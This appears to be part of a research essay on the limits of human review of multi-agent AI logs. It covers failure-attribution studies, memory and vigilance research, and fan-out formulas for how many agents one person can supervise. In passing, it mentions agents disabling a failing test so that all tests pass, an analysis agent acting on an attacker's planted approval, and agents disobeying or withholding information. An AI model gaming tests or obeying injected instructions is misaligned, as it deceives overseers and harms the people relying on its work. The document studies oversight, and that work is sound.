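| Gaps | Agents sometimes crashed their own containers | Restarts erase activity, and some transcripts end early |

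Most entries in the right-hand column have fairly simple remedies, such as timestamps and fixed identifiers. Huang and colleagues found that three widely used trace formats also record which agent delegated which step, but ordinary chat logs do not.

These remedies work best when someone has planned for the agents to communicate. The improvised message board in the Hugging Face case consisted of directory names, so its entries had no reliable field for an author. Some agents eventually tried to fix this by signing their messages. By the end of 13 July, at least 19 agents had published cryptographic keys, and they had sent 429 signed messages, less than 1% of the messages on the board.

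### Finding the agent and the step at fault

People find it difficult to assign blame even with much better records. *Which Agent Causes Task Failures and When?* (Zhang, Yin and colleagues, 2025) introduced Who&When, a dataset of 184 failed runs from 127 multi-agent systems. An algorithm assembled 126 of these systems, and the other was Magentic-One, a hand-built team of five agents. The agents tried to answer realistic questions, for instance by browsing the web. They took turns, so the order of events is clear. Runs by the automatically assembled teams had at most ten steps, and the longest Magentic-One run had 130.

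Three experts had to find the "decisive error" in each run, identified by the agent that made it and the step at which it occurred. An action is a decisive error if correcting it, and letting the later actions follow from the correction, would have turned failure into success. If several actions qualify, the earliest one counts.

The definition is exact, but applying it means imagining a run that never took place. In the invented trace of the orders table, agent A deleted the rows at 14:03:09. Agent B could have prevented this seven seconds earlier by asking which rows A meant, and A could have prevented it at 14:02:11 by questioning its own first guess, "Probably duplicates." Under the rule, the fault lies in that first guess if the guess was a mistake. A reader who thinks the guess was reasonable will blame B, or the deletion itself.

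The three experts spent 30.9, 30.2 and 23.2 hours, or about 27 minutes per run, even though most runs had ten steps or fewer. They marked 15 to 30% of their labels as uncertain. They then voted on each other's uncertain cases and discussed the remaining disagreements until everyone was persuaded. Zhang and colleagues explain that several agents often made mistakes in the same run, and that judging which mistake was the most serious can be subjective. The experts also had to visit websites to check whether an agent had overlooked a fact or the fact was not there. Saving the pages in the log would have made those visits unnecessary, but the experts would still have disagreed about which mistakes were the most serious.

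Models often failed to match the experts' agreed answers. The best method with GPT-4o, an OpenAI model from 2024, named the agent responsible for the failure in 53.5% of cases, and the best method for locating the error found the right step in 14.2%. Random guessing finds the right step 19% of the time in the short runs and 4% in those by Magentic-One. In runs of 93 steps or more, all three methods almost never found the right step. The methods were better at finding patterns, and all of them identified the Magentic-One agent that caused the most failures overall.

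These accuracies come from old models given simple instructions, so they are weak evidence of what current models can do. *Know the Shape, Find the Fault* (2026) describes several newer methods, including AgenTracer, a small model trained on runs with deliberately planted faults. It notes that these methods mainly use execution traces and don't explicitly account for which agents could communicate with which. The time the experts needed is less likely to be out of date, because human readers have not improved as models have.

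### Naming the kind of failure

In *Why Do Multi-Agent LLM Systems Fail?*, Cemri, Pan and colleagues (2025) studied what goes wrong rather than which agent is to blame. Their experts analysed 150 traces that averaged more than 15,000 lines each. At one line a second, reading one trace of that length takes over four hours. Each expert spent more than 20 hours on the analysis, which produced MAST, a taxonomy of 14 kinds of failure in three groups: flaws in the system's design, misalignment between agents, and poor checking of results.

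| Kind of failure | Share of failures |
|---|---|
| An agent repeats steps it has already completed | 15.7% |
| An agent's actions do not match its reasoning | 13.2% |
| An agent disobeys the task's instructions | 11.8% |
| An agent checks a result incorrectly | 9.1% |
| An agent ignores what another agent told it | 1.9% |
| An agent withholds information that another needs | 0.8% |

A reader has to compare lines that may be far apart to recognise either of the two most common failures. Withheld information is even harder to notice, because the message that the agent should have sent is not in the log. This may partly explain its low share of the failures.

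The experts eventually agreed closely on these labels, with a kappa of 0.88, where 1 means perfect agreement and 0 means no more than chance would produce. This took three rounds of revising the definitions, with about ten hours of discussion over 15 traces. A language model that applied the finished definitions agreed with the experts with a kappa of 0.77. The dataset published with *Why Do Multi-Agent LLM Systems Fail?* now contains more than 1,600 annotated traces.

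The high figure is largely due to those hours of discussion, which a reviewer facing an unfamiliar log won't have had. In *The Collaboration Tax* (2026), four experts judged whether agents had confirmed shared facts before relying on them, and their kappa was only 0.398. Several models in *MAESTRO* also sometimes attributed the same failure to different causes, even though they had the same definitions and the correct answers.

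With a good set of categories, a reader can learn the common failures fairly quickly but may still miss rare ones. *Understanding Communication Failures in Multi-Agent LLM Systems* (2026) sorts 3,211 failed runs into 17 broader categories and 26 specific kinds of failure. Random samples of 50 runs contained examples of every broader category but, on average, only 81% of the specific kinds, so a reviewer who reads 50 failed runs will miss about five of the 26. Samples of 500 runs contained 95% of the kinds on average, and even samples of 2,000 did not always include every kind. The rarest kinds included an agent misreading a tool's output or sharing information poorly.

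## Limits of memory and attention that apply to the reader

A reviewer can read every line of a record and still miss the failure in it. Psychologists have studied several reasons for this, including that people can hold only a few facts in mind at once and are poor at spotting things that rarely occur. The experiments in this section used word lists, clock dials, algebra problems and pictures of tools, not agent records, so applying their results to agent records is extrapolation, much safer in some cases than in others. The experts who labelled failed runs for Zhang and colleagues did read agent records, but that study measured their hours and disagreements, not what they forgot or overlooked.

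### Working memory

The best-known estimate of working memory capacity comes from the psychologist George Miller, who observed in 1956 that people can repeat a list of about seven items after hearing it once. He called the items chunks, because an item can be a digit, a word or any group that the person already knows as a unit. Miller used the number loosely. *The Legend of the Magical Number Seven* points out that he never claimed that a single mental faculty, limited to about seven items, explained all his examples.

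*The magical number 4 in short-term memory* (Cowan, 2001) drew on a wide variety of experiments and put the limit at three to five chunks. People exceed it by grouping items or repeating them to themselves, so this limit applies mainly to material that is too fast or too complex to group or repeat, such as a busy trace. *Modelling Working Memory Capacity* (2024) explains that psychologists still dispute how to define and measure the limit. Whether the limit is four or seven hardly matters for a reader of agent records, because ten agents with two relevant facts each produce twenty facts to remember.

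Expertise makes the chunks bigger, which is a stronger objection to any fixed number. Miller described a colleague who could repeat about 40 binary digits after teaching himself to recode them into larger numbers. In a 1973 experiment by William Chase and Herbert Simon, a chess master who saw a position from a real game for five seconds could put about 16 pieces back from memory, and a beginner about four. When the pieces were placed at random, the master did hardly better than the beginner. An experienced reviewer may likewise see "one test fails, the agent disables the test, all tests pass" as a single trick, but expertise helps only with familiar patterns. In the Hugging Face case, the agents had invented their conventions that week, so nobody had any practice with them.

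Working memory also limits how well people remember where each fact belongs. Oberauer (2019), in *Working Memory Capacity Limits Memory for Bindings*, showed students lists of two to eight words, each in its own frame on the screen. He then pointed to one frame and asked which word had been in it. The possible answers included other words from the list and, in many trials, new words. The students made more errors as the lists grew longer, but their wrong answers were nearly always other words from the list, so they still knew which words they had seen but had lost track of where each one belonged.

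To separate the two kinds of memory, Oberauer fitted a model to the answers. Suppose that the screen offers N words and that L of them come from the list. With probability b, a student remembers which word was in the frame. Failing that, with probability i, the student at least remembers which words were on the list and guesses among those. Otherwise the student guesses among all N. The chance of a correct answer is then

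b + (1 − b) × [i/L + (1 − i)/N].

As Oberauer's lists grew longer, the estimate of b (memory for which items went together) fell clearly, while the estimate of i (memory for the items themselves) showed no clear change. By analogy, a reader who has followed eight agents will remember that one deleted some rows and another switched off a test, but may name the wrong agent. Oberauer's lists lasted a few seconds and told no story, so a reader who understands what each agent is trying to do should make fewer such errors. Agent names that look alike, such as 23619E and 23619B, would lead to more of them.

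People also forget new facts quickly. In a 1959 experiment by Lloyd and Margaret Peterson, people heard three consonants and then had to count backwards. After 18 seconds, they recalled the consonants only about one time in ten. Someone reading 238 words a minute would read about 70 words of a log in that time. Later researchers attributed much of this forgetting to confusion with consonants from earlier trials, and people forgot little on their first trial. A trace can contain hundreds of similar row counts, so its reader may confuse them in the same way.

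### Three agents and one file

We can count the facts in an invented example. A settings file contains three values: a timeout of 30 seconds, 3 retries, and a cache that is off. Each agent reads the whole file, changes one setting in its own copy, and saves that copy over the original. The log shows only the setting each agent changed. A reader wants to know whether the agents' final reports are true.

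The reader has to track the three values in the file and the copies that agents have read but not yet saved. A copy counts as one fact if it matches the file; otherwise, each value that differs counts as one fact. The last column adds the new information on each line to what the reader carries over from the line before.

| Line | Entry in the log | File afterwards | Copies not yet saved | Facts in mind |
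|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | A reads the file | 30, 3, off | A: matches | 4 |
| 2 | B reads the file | 30, 3, off | A: matches; B: matches | 5 |
| 3 | A saves: timeout 60 | 60, 3, off | B: timeout 30 | 6 |
| 4 | C reads the file | 60, 3, off | B: timeout 30; C: matches | 5 |
| 5 | B saves: retries 5 | 30, 5, off | C: timeout 60, retries 3 | 6 |
| 6 | C saves: cache on | 60, 3, on | None | 6 |
| 7 | A reports that the timeout is now 60 | 60, 3, on | None | 4 |
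| 8 | B reports that retries are now 5 | 60, 3, on | None | 4 |
| 9 | C reports that the cache is now on | 60, 3, on | None | 4 |

B's report is false because C's save restored the old number of retries. A's report is true only by luck. B had undone A's change, and C's save restored it because C happened to read the file after A's save and before B's.

The count stays below Miller's seven but exceeds Cowan's upper limit of five on all three lines where an agent saves the file. Most of the facts are also bindings of the kind that Oberauer's students lost. After line 3, for example, the timeout is 60 in the file and 30 in B's copy, and a reader who swaps the two will misjudge line 5. A real file would have more than three settings, and in a real log the nine lines would be scattered among lines from other agents.

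The numbers depend on the counting rule. A programmer who knows this problem as a "lost update" would look for any agent that saves an old copy, and would need fewer facts to find it.

### Cognitive load

Cognitive load theory, which the educational psychologist John Sweller developed from the 1980s onwards, offers a more general way to count. *A Cognitive Load Theory Approach to Defining and Measuring Task Complexity* (Chen, Paas and Sweller, 2023) defines an element as anything that a person has to process and learn. Elements interact if the person can understand them only together, and the load on working memory depends on how many elements interact. A student can learn that Na stands for sodium without thinking about chlorine, so memorising a hundred chemical symbols takes a long time but puts little load on working memory at any moment. To solve 3x = 9, a beginner has to relate the equation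 to the steps 3x/3 = 9/3 and x = 3, which together contain 15 interacting symbols. Someone who knows algebra recalls the method as a unit and has far fewer elements to handle.

By this measure, the length of a log is a poor predictor of how hard it is to understand. Eight hours of "running" messages are tedious, but the reader can judge each line alone. The nine lines about the settings file are much harder, because the reader cannot judge line 8 without lines 4, 5 and 6.

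Chen and colleagues distinguish intrinsic load, which comes from the complexity of the material, from extraneous load, which comes from its presentation. In the example, three agents overwrote one another's work. Explaining what happened to B's change requires connecting B's save with C's earlier reading and later save, so that load is intrinsic. A reader who only wants to check B's report faces extraneous load, because the log doesn't display the file and the reader has to reconstruct it. If the log printed the whole file after every save, this reader could compare line 8 with line 6 and would need only two facts.

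The main evidence for the theory comes from teaching. Beginners usually learn more from studying a solved problem than from solving an equivalent one themselves, because they don't have to search through possible steps. For students who already know the method, this advantage shrinks and can reverse. If the same holds for agent records, explanatory notes in a trace will help a new reviewer and may slow down an experienced one. This is a fairly long extrapolation, since students are meant to remember a method, whereas a reviewer has to judge a case once.

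Researchers have trouble measuring the types of load separately. The theory long included germane load, the effort that goes into building knowledge, but *From Cognitive Load Theory to Collaborative Cognitive Load Theory* quotes a critic who considers it "essentially indistinguishable from intrinsic load". *Development and Validation of Two Instruments* describes questionnaires meant to measure all three types. Chen and colleagues concede that researchers can count the elements on a page but can only use tests or a teacher's judgment to estimate what a person already knows. So nobody can say how much of a particular reviewer's load comes from the format of the log.

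If similar reviewers read about the same events in two formats and do better with one, the difference must be due to presentation. *Cognitive Load Measurement Methods for Usability Testing* (2026) applies the same distinction between content and presentation to software interfaces, which resemble a trace viewer more than an algebra lesson does.

### Long watches

During the Second World War, the psychologist Norman Mackworth studied why radar operators missed signals late in their shifts. In the experiment he published in 1948, people watched a pointer that moved one step each second around a blank dial. Twelve times in each half-hour, at irregular intervals, the pointer jumped two steps, and they had to press a key. They missed about 15% of these double jumps in the first half-hour and more than a quarter in each later half-hour of a two-hour watch. This decline in detecting rare signals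 is called the vigilance decrement. Mackworth found that alternating half an hour of watching with half an hour of rest largely prevented it.

Raja Parasuraman reported in 1979 that observers lose sensitivity to signals mainly when events come quickly and each one has to be compared with something in memory. In a 2008 review, he and two colleagues argued that watching for rare signals is hard and stressful, although it looks like doing nothing. Other psychologists doubt that observers become worse at perceiving signals, because people who grow more reluctant to press the key to report a signal produce similar data.

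A person supervising a live stream of agent actions is in a similar position to Mackworth's observers. The lines appear at a pace the supervisor doesn't control, most need no response, and they can recognise a bad one only by comparing it with earlier lines. It seems reasonable to expect their detection of bad lines to decline within the first hour, though the size of the decline could be quite different from what Mackworth found.

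Mackworth's observers are a weak comparison for someone reading a finished transcript, who sets the pace, can go back, and reads meaningful text. The observers also knew exactly what a signal looked like, which a reviewer often doesn't. Experiments on absent-minded reading are probably more relevant. In 2010, Erik Reichle and colleagues tracked the eyes of four people while they read the whole of *Sense and Sensibility*. When the readers' minds wandered, their eyes kept moving along the lines, but the movements depended less on how common the words were. A reviewer can scroll through a transcript in the same state and believe they have read it.

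### Rare problems

People also miss more when there is little to find, even in a short session. Wolfe, Horowitz and Kenner (2005), in *Rare targets are often missed in visual search*, had observers look for tools in cluttered pictures. Observers missed 7% of the tools when half of the pictures contained one, and 30% when only one picture in a hundred did. If these rates held for transcript review, a reviewer with 1,000 transcripts, ten of them with a serious problem, would miss about three of the ten, compared with about one at the 7% rate.

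Two changes in behaviour seem to produce the effect. According to Cox (2026), in *The low-prevalence effect vs. prevalence induced concept change*, observers who rarely find a target give up sooner on each picture, and they also demand stronger evidence before they report one. The demand for stronger evidence can be rational. If a proportion p of the pictures contain a target, an observer who wants to make as few errors as possible should report one only when the evidence is at least

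(1 − p)/p × (cost of a false alarm ÷ cost of a miss)

times as likely with a target as without. If both errors cost the same, the threshold is 1 when half of the pictures contain a target and 99 when one in a hundred does. For a reviewer of agents, a miss can cost far more than a false alarm. If it costs 99 times as much, the threshold at 1% falls back to 1. But the reviewer may pay for false alarms immediately, in wasted hours and irritated colleagues, while someone else pays for the miss much later.

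Fleck and Mitroff (2007), in *Rare Targets Are Rarely Missed in Correctable Search*, argue that many of these errors are slips of the hand. They repeated the comparison with 20 people but let half of them press a key to reverse their previous answer. When 2% of the pictures contained a tool, people without this option missed 31% of the tools and people with it missed 10%. Rarity had no significant effect on the people who could correct their answers. They had often noticed the tool just after answering "no".

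On this evidence, a reviewer who can reopen a transcript is better off than a supervisor whose approval immediately deletes something. But being able to correct an answer doesn't always help. In 2009, Wolfe's group reported that people missed many rare targets in images resembling luggage X-rays even when they could change their answers. Fleck and Mitroff's observers also answered in under three seconds on average, whereas someone who spends twenty minutes on a transcript will probably make few slips of that kind and may make more errors of interpretation.

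Evidence is mixed on whether professionals miss more targets when targets are rare. *Even expert mammographers can miss breast cancer cases* describes a study in which researchers slipped 50 cancer cases into a hospital's normal screening work over nine months. The radiologists missed 30% of them. When six radiologists later read the same images in a session where half of the cases were cancers, they missed 12%. An earlier study of radiologists, cited by Fleck and Mitroff, found no significant effect of rarity.

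A single kind of target can be much rarer than targets as a whole. In *The ultra-rare-item effect*, Mitroff and Biggs analysed millions of searches from a phone game about screening luggage. Players found 92% of the illegal items that appeared more than 1% of the time but only 27% of those that appeared less than 0.15%, according to the Association for Psychological Science. In the Hugging Face case, agents considered alerting a human in 0.2% to 0.5% of the transcripts, so anyone who spot-checks the model's search for these transcripts is looking for something nearly as rare as the rarest items in the game.

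Vague instructions can make readers miss more when the things they cover are rare. In an experiment in *How did I miss that?*, people searched at the same time for particular objects and for anything in certain broad categories. When the category objects were the rarer kind, people missed 37.5% of them but only 5% of the particular objects. The gap disappeared when the category objects were four times as common, so breadth alone doesn't explain it. A reviewer who has a list of known failures and an instruction to report "anything else that looks odd" has much the same task.

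Trying harder probably won't stop readers from missing rare failures. Scientific American's *Why We Don't See Lions, Bombs and Breast Cancers* notes that people have little voluntary control over how they respond to rarity. Wolfe's group tested seven remedies, including working in pairs and slower responses. *Individual differences predict low prevalence visual search performance* reports that only one helped. Inserting short periods with many targets, and telling people whether they had answered correctly, reduced misses but produced more false alarms. A company could copy this by occasionally giving its reviewers a batch of transcripts with planted failures.

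All these experiments used pictures, so their percentages don't apply to transcripts. A tool in a picture is visible at a glance, but a failure in a transcript may consist of two lines that look harmless separately but contradict each other. The prediction that reviewers will stop too early when they rarely find anything still seems fairly safe, because it depends more on motivation and habit than on vision.

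### Situation awareness

A supervisor can notice every important line and still not know what is happening. In 1995 Mica Endsley, an engineer who studied pilots, divided situation awareness into three levels: perceiving the relevant facts, comprehending what they mean together, and projecting what will happen next. In the settings file example, a supervisor perceives on line 5 that B has saved the file. To comprehend the line, the supervisor must realise that B has also undone A's change. A supervisor who projected ahead on line 4 would have expected this, because B still had an old copy, and could have stopped B in time.

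To measure situation awareness, Endsley froze a flight simulation at random moments, blanked the displays, and asked the pilot what was happening and what would happen next. The same method could be used to test people who supervise agents. Debra Jones and Endsley classified the situation awareness errors in a set of aviation incident reports and found that about three quarters were failures to perceive something.

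People who supervise automation seem to have a different weakness. In another 1995 experiment, Endsley and Esin Kiris had people make navigation decisions for a car with varying amounts of help from an expert system, which then failed. Those who had left the decisions entirely to the system took longer to decide after it failed. They had perceived the facts about as well as the others but understood them less well. Endsley and Kiris attributed this to the shift from working on a problem to passively watching the system solve it.

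Reading agent records is passive in this way too, so the experiment is among the more relevant ones in this section, though its participants dealt with only one system and had short, clear problems. A programmer who used to write the export tests knew why each one was there. After a few months of reading an agent's reports about tests, they may see that the agent has disabled one and not remember what it protected against.

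Critics such as John Flach warned early on that situation awareness can become a circular explanation, in which people blame an operator's mistake on lost situation awareness and then cite the mistake as evidence of the loss. The statement "the reviewer lacked situation awareness" in an incident report explains nothing unless the report also identifies which fact the reviewer had missed or misunderstood.

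### Finding what matters

Woods, Patterson and Roth (1998), in *Can We Ever Escape from Data Overload?*, consider quantity, the focus of most complaints about overload, only part of the problem. They had studied control rooms, cockpits and operating theatres, and found that engineers usually treated overload either as clutter, to be fixed by showing fewer items on the screen, or as a shortage of time, to be fixed by automation. Neither remedy had worked well, because filters removed items that later turned out to matter, and people had to keep track of the automated helpers as well.

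Woods and colleagues argue that the main difficulty is finding what is significant when nobody can say in advance what that will be. Their examples show how much an item's meaning depends on its context. During the Apollo 11 landing, a 1202 alarm appeared on the astronauts' display. Flight controllers had worked out that certain alarms were harmless if they occurred once and other readings looked normal, but could require them to abort the landing if the alarms kept recurring and other readings looked abnormal. During the civil war in Zaire in 1997, many reports said that one town or another had fallen to the rebels. The fall of one town meant that the rebels were pursuing refugees, and the fall of another meant that a neighbouring country had entered the war.

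The significance of one line in an agent's log can depend on another. "312 rows deleted" is routine if the agent found 312 duplicates and alarming if it found only 309. A filter that hides successful commands or keeps only errors would remove the line in both cases.

People can be very good at spotting significant patterns in dense data when they know what normal looks like and the layout is consistent. In 1977, the astronomer Jerry Ehman was reading a printout of radio signals, a page of digits and letters in 50 columns, when he wrote "Wow!" next to the sequence 6EQUJ5. He knew that most entries should be low and that a passing source in the sky would produce this kind of rise and fall, and the printout put the signals from each channel in a fixed place. A new reviewer of a multi-agent system often has neither that knowledge nor a consistent layout.

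Woods and colleagues based their diagnosis on cases rather than an experiment. Their point about context is hard to dispute and applies to agent records as well as alarms. But their claim that people are the only known cognitive system that can pick out what is interesting in a changing context is out of date. Language models now do this constantly, though they make errors of their own. For example, the analysis agent that accepted an attacker's approval from "the board" had read the right passage but misunderstood its context.

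The same three researchers, Patterson, Roth and Woods, then watched professionals search a large set of documents for what mattered. In *Predicting Vulnerabilities in Computer-Supported Inferential Analysis under Data Overload* (2001), they had ten intelligence analysts with 7 to 30 years of experience investigate the loss of the first Ariane 5 rocket in 1996. The rocket exploded shortly after lift-off because its designers had reused software from the slower Ariane 4, and a velocity value grew too large for the software to handle. The analysts had some related knowledge but had not followed the case. They had to brief the researchers on when and why the accident happened and what its immediate consequences were.

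The analysts worked alone with a database of about 2,000 documents, mostly press reports, in sessions of three to four hours. About 60% of the documents dealt directly with the accident and only about 5% were irrelevant, so the analysts could not solve the problem by filtering out the irrelevant ones. The researchers had marked nine documents as especially informative. The analysts thought aloud as they worked, and could search by keyword, sort the results by date or relevance, and copy passages into a text file.

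The results do not include two of the analysts. One investigated the wrong accident, and the other refused to finish without a printer because he normally laid printed documents side by side and marked contradictions on them. He presumably used paper to keep track of more than he could hold in working memory.

The remaining eight all narrowed their search by adding keywords or dates until the list looked manageable, at 22 to 419 documents, and then chose from it by title and date. They each opened 4 to 29 documents, at most 1.5% of the database, and based their briefings mainly on one to four of them. Half of them relied on at least one of the nine best documents.

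| Average per analyst | Relied on at least one of the best documents | Relied on none of them |
|---|---|---|
| Time spent | 78 minutes | 32 minutes |
| Documents read | 22 | 7 |
| Best documents read, of 9 | 3 | 0.5 |
| Inaccurate statements in the briefing | 0 | 1.5 |
| Topics left out, of 20 | 9 | 9.5 |

The analysts who read more made no false statements, but they left out almost as many topics as the others. All eight missed some of the best documents without realising it. Experience doesn't explain the difference in false statements, since both groups averaged about 11 years. Patterson and colleagues attribute it to persistence, after checking nine other explanations. This is a plausible guess rather than a finding, because each group had only four people and the groups were formed according to what people had read. One of the four quick readers also made no false statements.

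OpenAI's staff narrowed their material in much the same way when they chose the first 285 transcripts in the Hugging Face case, but the tracing test showed them how much was missing. The Ariane analysts had no such test and could not tell from their search results what they had missed.

Patterson and colleagues traced the false statements to three causes, including default assumptions and errors in the documents. One analyst assumed that insurance would cover the four satellites on board, as it often does, but these were uninsured. Two other documents gave contradictory reasons why the rocket had swivelled. Of two analysts who read both, one noticed the conflict and chose the better source. The other reached the contradictory document last, while thinking about a different question, and gave no sign of noticing. He stopped after 32 minutes because, judging by the remaining titles, "it looks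 like I won't come up with anything new".

Most of the documents already contained someone's interpretation, so the analysts spent their time comparing explanations and judging sources instead of working from raw observations. Agent transcripts also mix results with the agent's own account of them, so the study is closer to reading agent records than any of the laboratory experiments are. It still understates the difficulty of reading agent records, because journalists write for strangers and give their articles titles.

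Outdated information caused the errors that were hardest to catch. The same analyst reported that the scientists would abandon the satellite programme. That was the expectation on the day after the accident, but within seven months they decided to rebuild all four satellites. He hadn't opened any document that reported the decision. A second source from the week of the accident would have supported his claim, so the usual advice to corroborate a claim doesn't help here. Agent records can go out of date within seconds. In the settings example, the number of retries was 5 after line 5 and 3 after line 6. A reviewer who checked B's report against B's own transcript would find no discrepancy, because only C's transcript records the change.

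## How many agents one person can supervise

A person who supervises several agents runs short of time as well as working memory. While they read one agent's record, the others keep working, finish, or stop and wait. Researchers who study robot teams use the term "fan-out" for the number of robots one person can operate without the work suffering. Their formula applies fairly well to software agents and gives small numbers. Even these numbers are too high when the agents affect one another or make errors that nobody notices.

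### The fan-out formula

Olsen and Goodrich, in *Metrics for Evaluating Human-Robot Interactions*, derive fan-out from two times. Neglect time is how long a robot can go without attention before its performance falls below an acceptable level. Interaction time is how long the operator then needs to get it working properly again. If a robot alternates between the two, it takes up this share of the operator's time:

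interaction time / (neglect time + interaction time)

The operator can add robots until the shares add up to 1. The fan-out is therefore the inverse of one robot's share:

fan-out = (neglect time + interaction time) / interaction time = neglect time / interaction time + 1

For a software agent, neglect time runs from an instruction until the agent finishes, gets stuck, needs an answer or starts doing something wrong. Interaction time is mostly spent reading, because the supervisor has to find out what the agent did and judge it, while the next instruction may be only a line or two long.

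Suppose each agent works unattended for 12 minutes, then stops until the supervisor has spent 4 minutes reading its record. The supervisor reads agent A's record from 10:00 to 10:04, then B's, C's and D's, and finishes with D at 10:16, just as A stops again. One person can supervise four agents this way, with no time left over.

| Unattended work | Reading | Recovering context | Fan-out |
|---|---|---|---|
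| 12 minutes | 4 minutes | None | 12/4 + 1 = 4 |
| 12 minutes | 4 minutes | 2 minutes | 12/6 + 1 = 3 |
| 12 minutes | 10 minutes | None | 12/10 + 1 = 2.2 |
| 12 minutes | 10 minutes | 2 minutes | 12/12 + 1 = 2 |

Olsen and Goodrich divide an interaction into four parts: choosing which robot to help, recovering context, planning what the robot should do, and expressing the plan as a command. Recovering context means remembering what the robot is for and where it had got to. They think this is probably what limits fan-out most, however capable the robots are. They expect choosing a robot and recovering context to take more effort as the number of robots grows, so interaction time isn't really constant.

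In *Fan-out* (2004), Olsen and Wood tested the formula with simulated robots that searched a maze for targets. People raced in groups of eight, each controlling 18 robots. They competed for prize money because earlier volunteers had often not tried very hard. Simple robots stopped at the first obstacle, others bounced off it, and the most capable planned a way around it. On average, people kept 1.5 simple robots, 2.9 bouncing robots or 5.1 planning robots active at once. With fewer obstacles, they kept 9.1 planning robots active.

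Olsen and Wood then divided the average time that a robot stayed active after a command by the number of active robots. If the formula holds, the result is the interaction time, which should be the same for all three kinds of robot because they had the same controls. The results were close, ranging from 2.8 to 3.1. This supports the formula less than it appears to, because the quotient is the average time between commands. People gave commands at about the same pace whichever robots they had, and better robots needed fewer commands.

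Two other results are relevant to agent records. When Olsen and Wood replaced the display with one that required scrolling, the number of active planning robots fell from 5.1 to 4.0, although the robots were the same. When they slowed the bouncing robots down, people could keep 4.4 active rather than 1.6, but the effort per interaction rose by about 40%, which they attribute to monitoring and switching among more robots.

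### Longer runs leave more to read

At 238 words a minute, a supervisor can read about 950 words in 4 minutes. *ParallelPilot* (Long, Shi et al., 2026) cites an Anthropic figure that one user task produces roughly 12 actions and 3,200 words. Reading all of that takes more than 13 minutes. If each agent works unattended for 12 minutes, this reading time reduces the fan-out, the number of agents one person can supervise, to 1.9.

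More autonomous agents might seem to solve the problem, because they can work longer between interruptions. But a robot that has driven for an hour leaves its operator one position to look at, whereas an agent that has worked for an hour leaves an hour's worth of text. If an agent writes k times as fast as a person reads, and the supervisor reads a share f of the text, then

interaction time = f × k × neglect time, and fan-out = 1/(f × k) + 1.

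Letting agents run longer unattended raises the fan-out, the number of agents one person can supervise, only if the supervisor reads a smaller share of each record. Long and colleagues cite measurements of coding agents that write 34 to 47 tokens a second, while an average reader reads about 5.3, so k, the ratio of writing speed to reading speed, is at least 6.4. At that ratio, a supervisor who reads everything can supervise about 1.2 agents, and one who wants to supervise four can read only about 5% of the text. Agents that spend much of their time waiting for tests write less, so k may be a good deal lower in practice.

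### Waiting for the supervisor

The formula assumes that the supervisor turns to each agent as soon as it needs help. Cummings and Mitchell (2008), in *Predicting Controller Capacity in Supervisory Control of Multiple UAVs*, add two kinds of waiting. A drone may wait because its operator is busy with another, or because the operator hasn't noticed that it needs help. They add this waiting time to the interaction time:

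fan-out = neglect time / (interaction time + waiting time) + 1

In one study, people supervised four simulated drones on a mission against air defences. The predicted number of drones one person could supervise fell by up to 67% when the prediction included the time drones spent waiting for the operator. Most of this delay came from operators who had not noticed a problem. Even with highly automated drones that needed the operator only for exceptions, capacity fell by 36%.

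The adjustment is rather harsh, because an agent's idle time doesn't use up the supervisor's time. If each agent in the example waits 4 minutes, the adjusted fan-out is 12/8 + 1 = 2.5, but the supervisor could still serve five agents, with each idle for part of every cycle. The lower number makes sense for drones, which may miss a target or crash while they wait. A coding agent that has stopped to ask a question usually only loses time, but one that has gone wrong and is still running is more like a drone.

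Agents face long waits well before the supervisor is fully busy. Suppose many agents send requests at random times, and the supervisor handles them in order. Each request takes 4 minutes on average, but the time varies widely. If u is the share of time the supervisor is busy, a standard result of queueing theory gives an average wait of 4 × u/(1 − u) minutes.

| Supervisor occupied | Average wait before the supervisor starts reading |
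|---|---|
| 50% | 4 minutes |
| 70% | 9 minutes |
| 80% | 16 minutes |
| 90% | 36 minutes |
| 95% | 76 minutes |

A supervisor who falls behind can catch up only in spare time. If one record takes 20 minutes to read instead of 4, the extra 16 minutes delay every record queued behind it. A supervisor who is normally occupied half the time clears this backlog in about 32 minutes, but one who is occupied 90% of the time needs 160 minutes.

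With only a few agents, the waits are shorter, because an agent already waiting makes no new requests. If working and reading times vary randomly around 12 and 4 minutes, four agents keep the supervisor busy 79% of the time and wait about 4 minutes for each reading to start. On average, 2.4 of them are working, compared with three under the perfect timetable. Adding two more agents raises the average number working only to 2.8 and more than doubles the wait, to 9 minutes.

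Cummings and Mitchell cite several studies in which operators performed significantly worse once they were busy more than 70% of the time. In this example, the supervisor is busy 65% of the time with three agents and more than 70% with four.

### Developers who run several coding agents

People who use coding agents in parallel mostly run about as many as these calculations suggest. Long and colleagues interviewed 14 developers and researchers from their own organisation at Microsoft who regularly worked this way. Eight usually had three sessions open, and most had between two and four. The most they had run at once ranged from three to eight, except for one person who had delegated small, isolated problems to 20 sessions in the cloud.

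The developers generally started a second agent while they waited for the first, which is how a robot operator uses neglect time. One developer who ran five or six at once was "pretty much always answering questions from the machine". Another returned to a session and could neither remember nor find what he had told the agent to do. Seven of the 14 kept written logs of decisions and results to make returning to a session easier. Developers most consistently missed the signals that needed the quickest response, which were errors and requests for clarification. Some found an agent stuck on a question only when they happened to look.

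Long and colleagues then built ParallelPilot, a tool that works out which tasks can run at the same time, keeps a summary of each session, and shows the state of every agent on a dashboard. An agent's card blinks when the agent needs an answer. Sixteen developers each worked on two small projects for up to 20 minutes, one with the tool and one without. Each project had six tickets, or separate pieces of work.

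| Average result | Without ParallelPilot | With ParallelPilot |
|---|---|---|
| Most agents in use at once | 2.31 | 3.25 |
| Tickets completed, of 6 | 4.19 | 5.69 |
| Tickets completed per minute | 0.272 | 0.445 |
| Mental effort of tracking agents, from 1 to 7 | 4.63 | 2.75 |
| Noticing when agents finished or needed help, from 1 to 7 | 3.63 | 6.19 |
| Feeling in control, from 1 to 7 | 3.94 | 4.31 (not significant) |
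| Success in redirecting agents, from 1 to 7 | 3.94 | 4.13 (not significant) |

In the formula's terms, the tool seems to have reduced the time spent choosing an agent and recovering context, and the time agents waited unnoticed. It did not clearly help developers correct an agent that was going wrong. One participant preferred to work without it and said they ended up "not thinking as hard" when using it.

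The gain of about one agent may not carry over to ordinary work. The researchers left out code review and merging, so participants did little of the reading that takes up most of the interaction time in the earlier example. They checked lightly that the code contained the changes for each completed ticket, but this did not measure quality. All but one participant also rated themselves as beginners or only somewhat experienced at running agents in parallel.

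Wu, Wermke and colleagues (2026), in *From Delegation to Action Approval*, surveyed 203 developers who use coding agents. Of these, 58% found it very or extremely demanding to keep track of changes across files, sessions or agents, and 59% said the same of understanding and reviewing code they had not written. Yet 83% agreed that agents reduced their workload, and 72% agreed that agents reduced the mental effort of their tasks.

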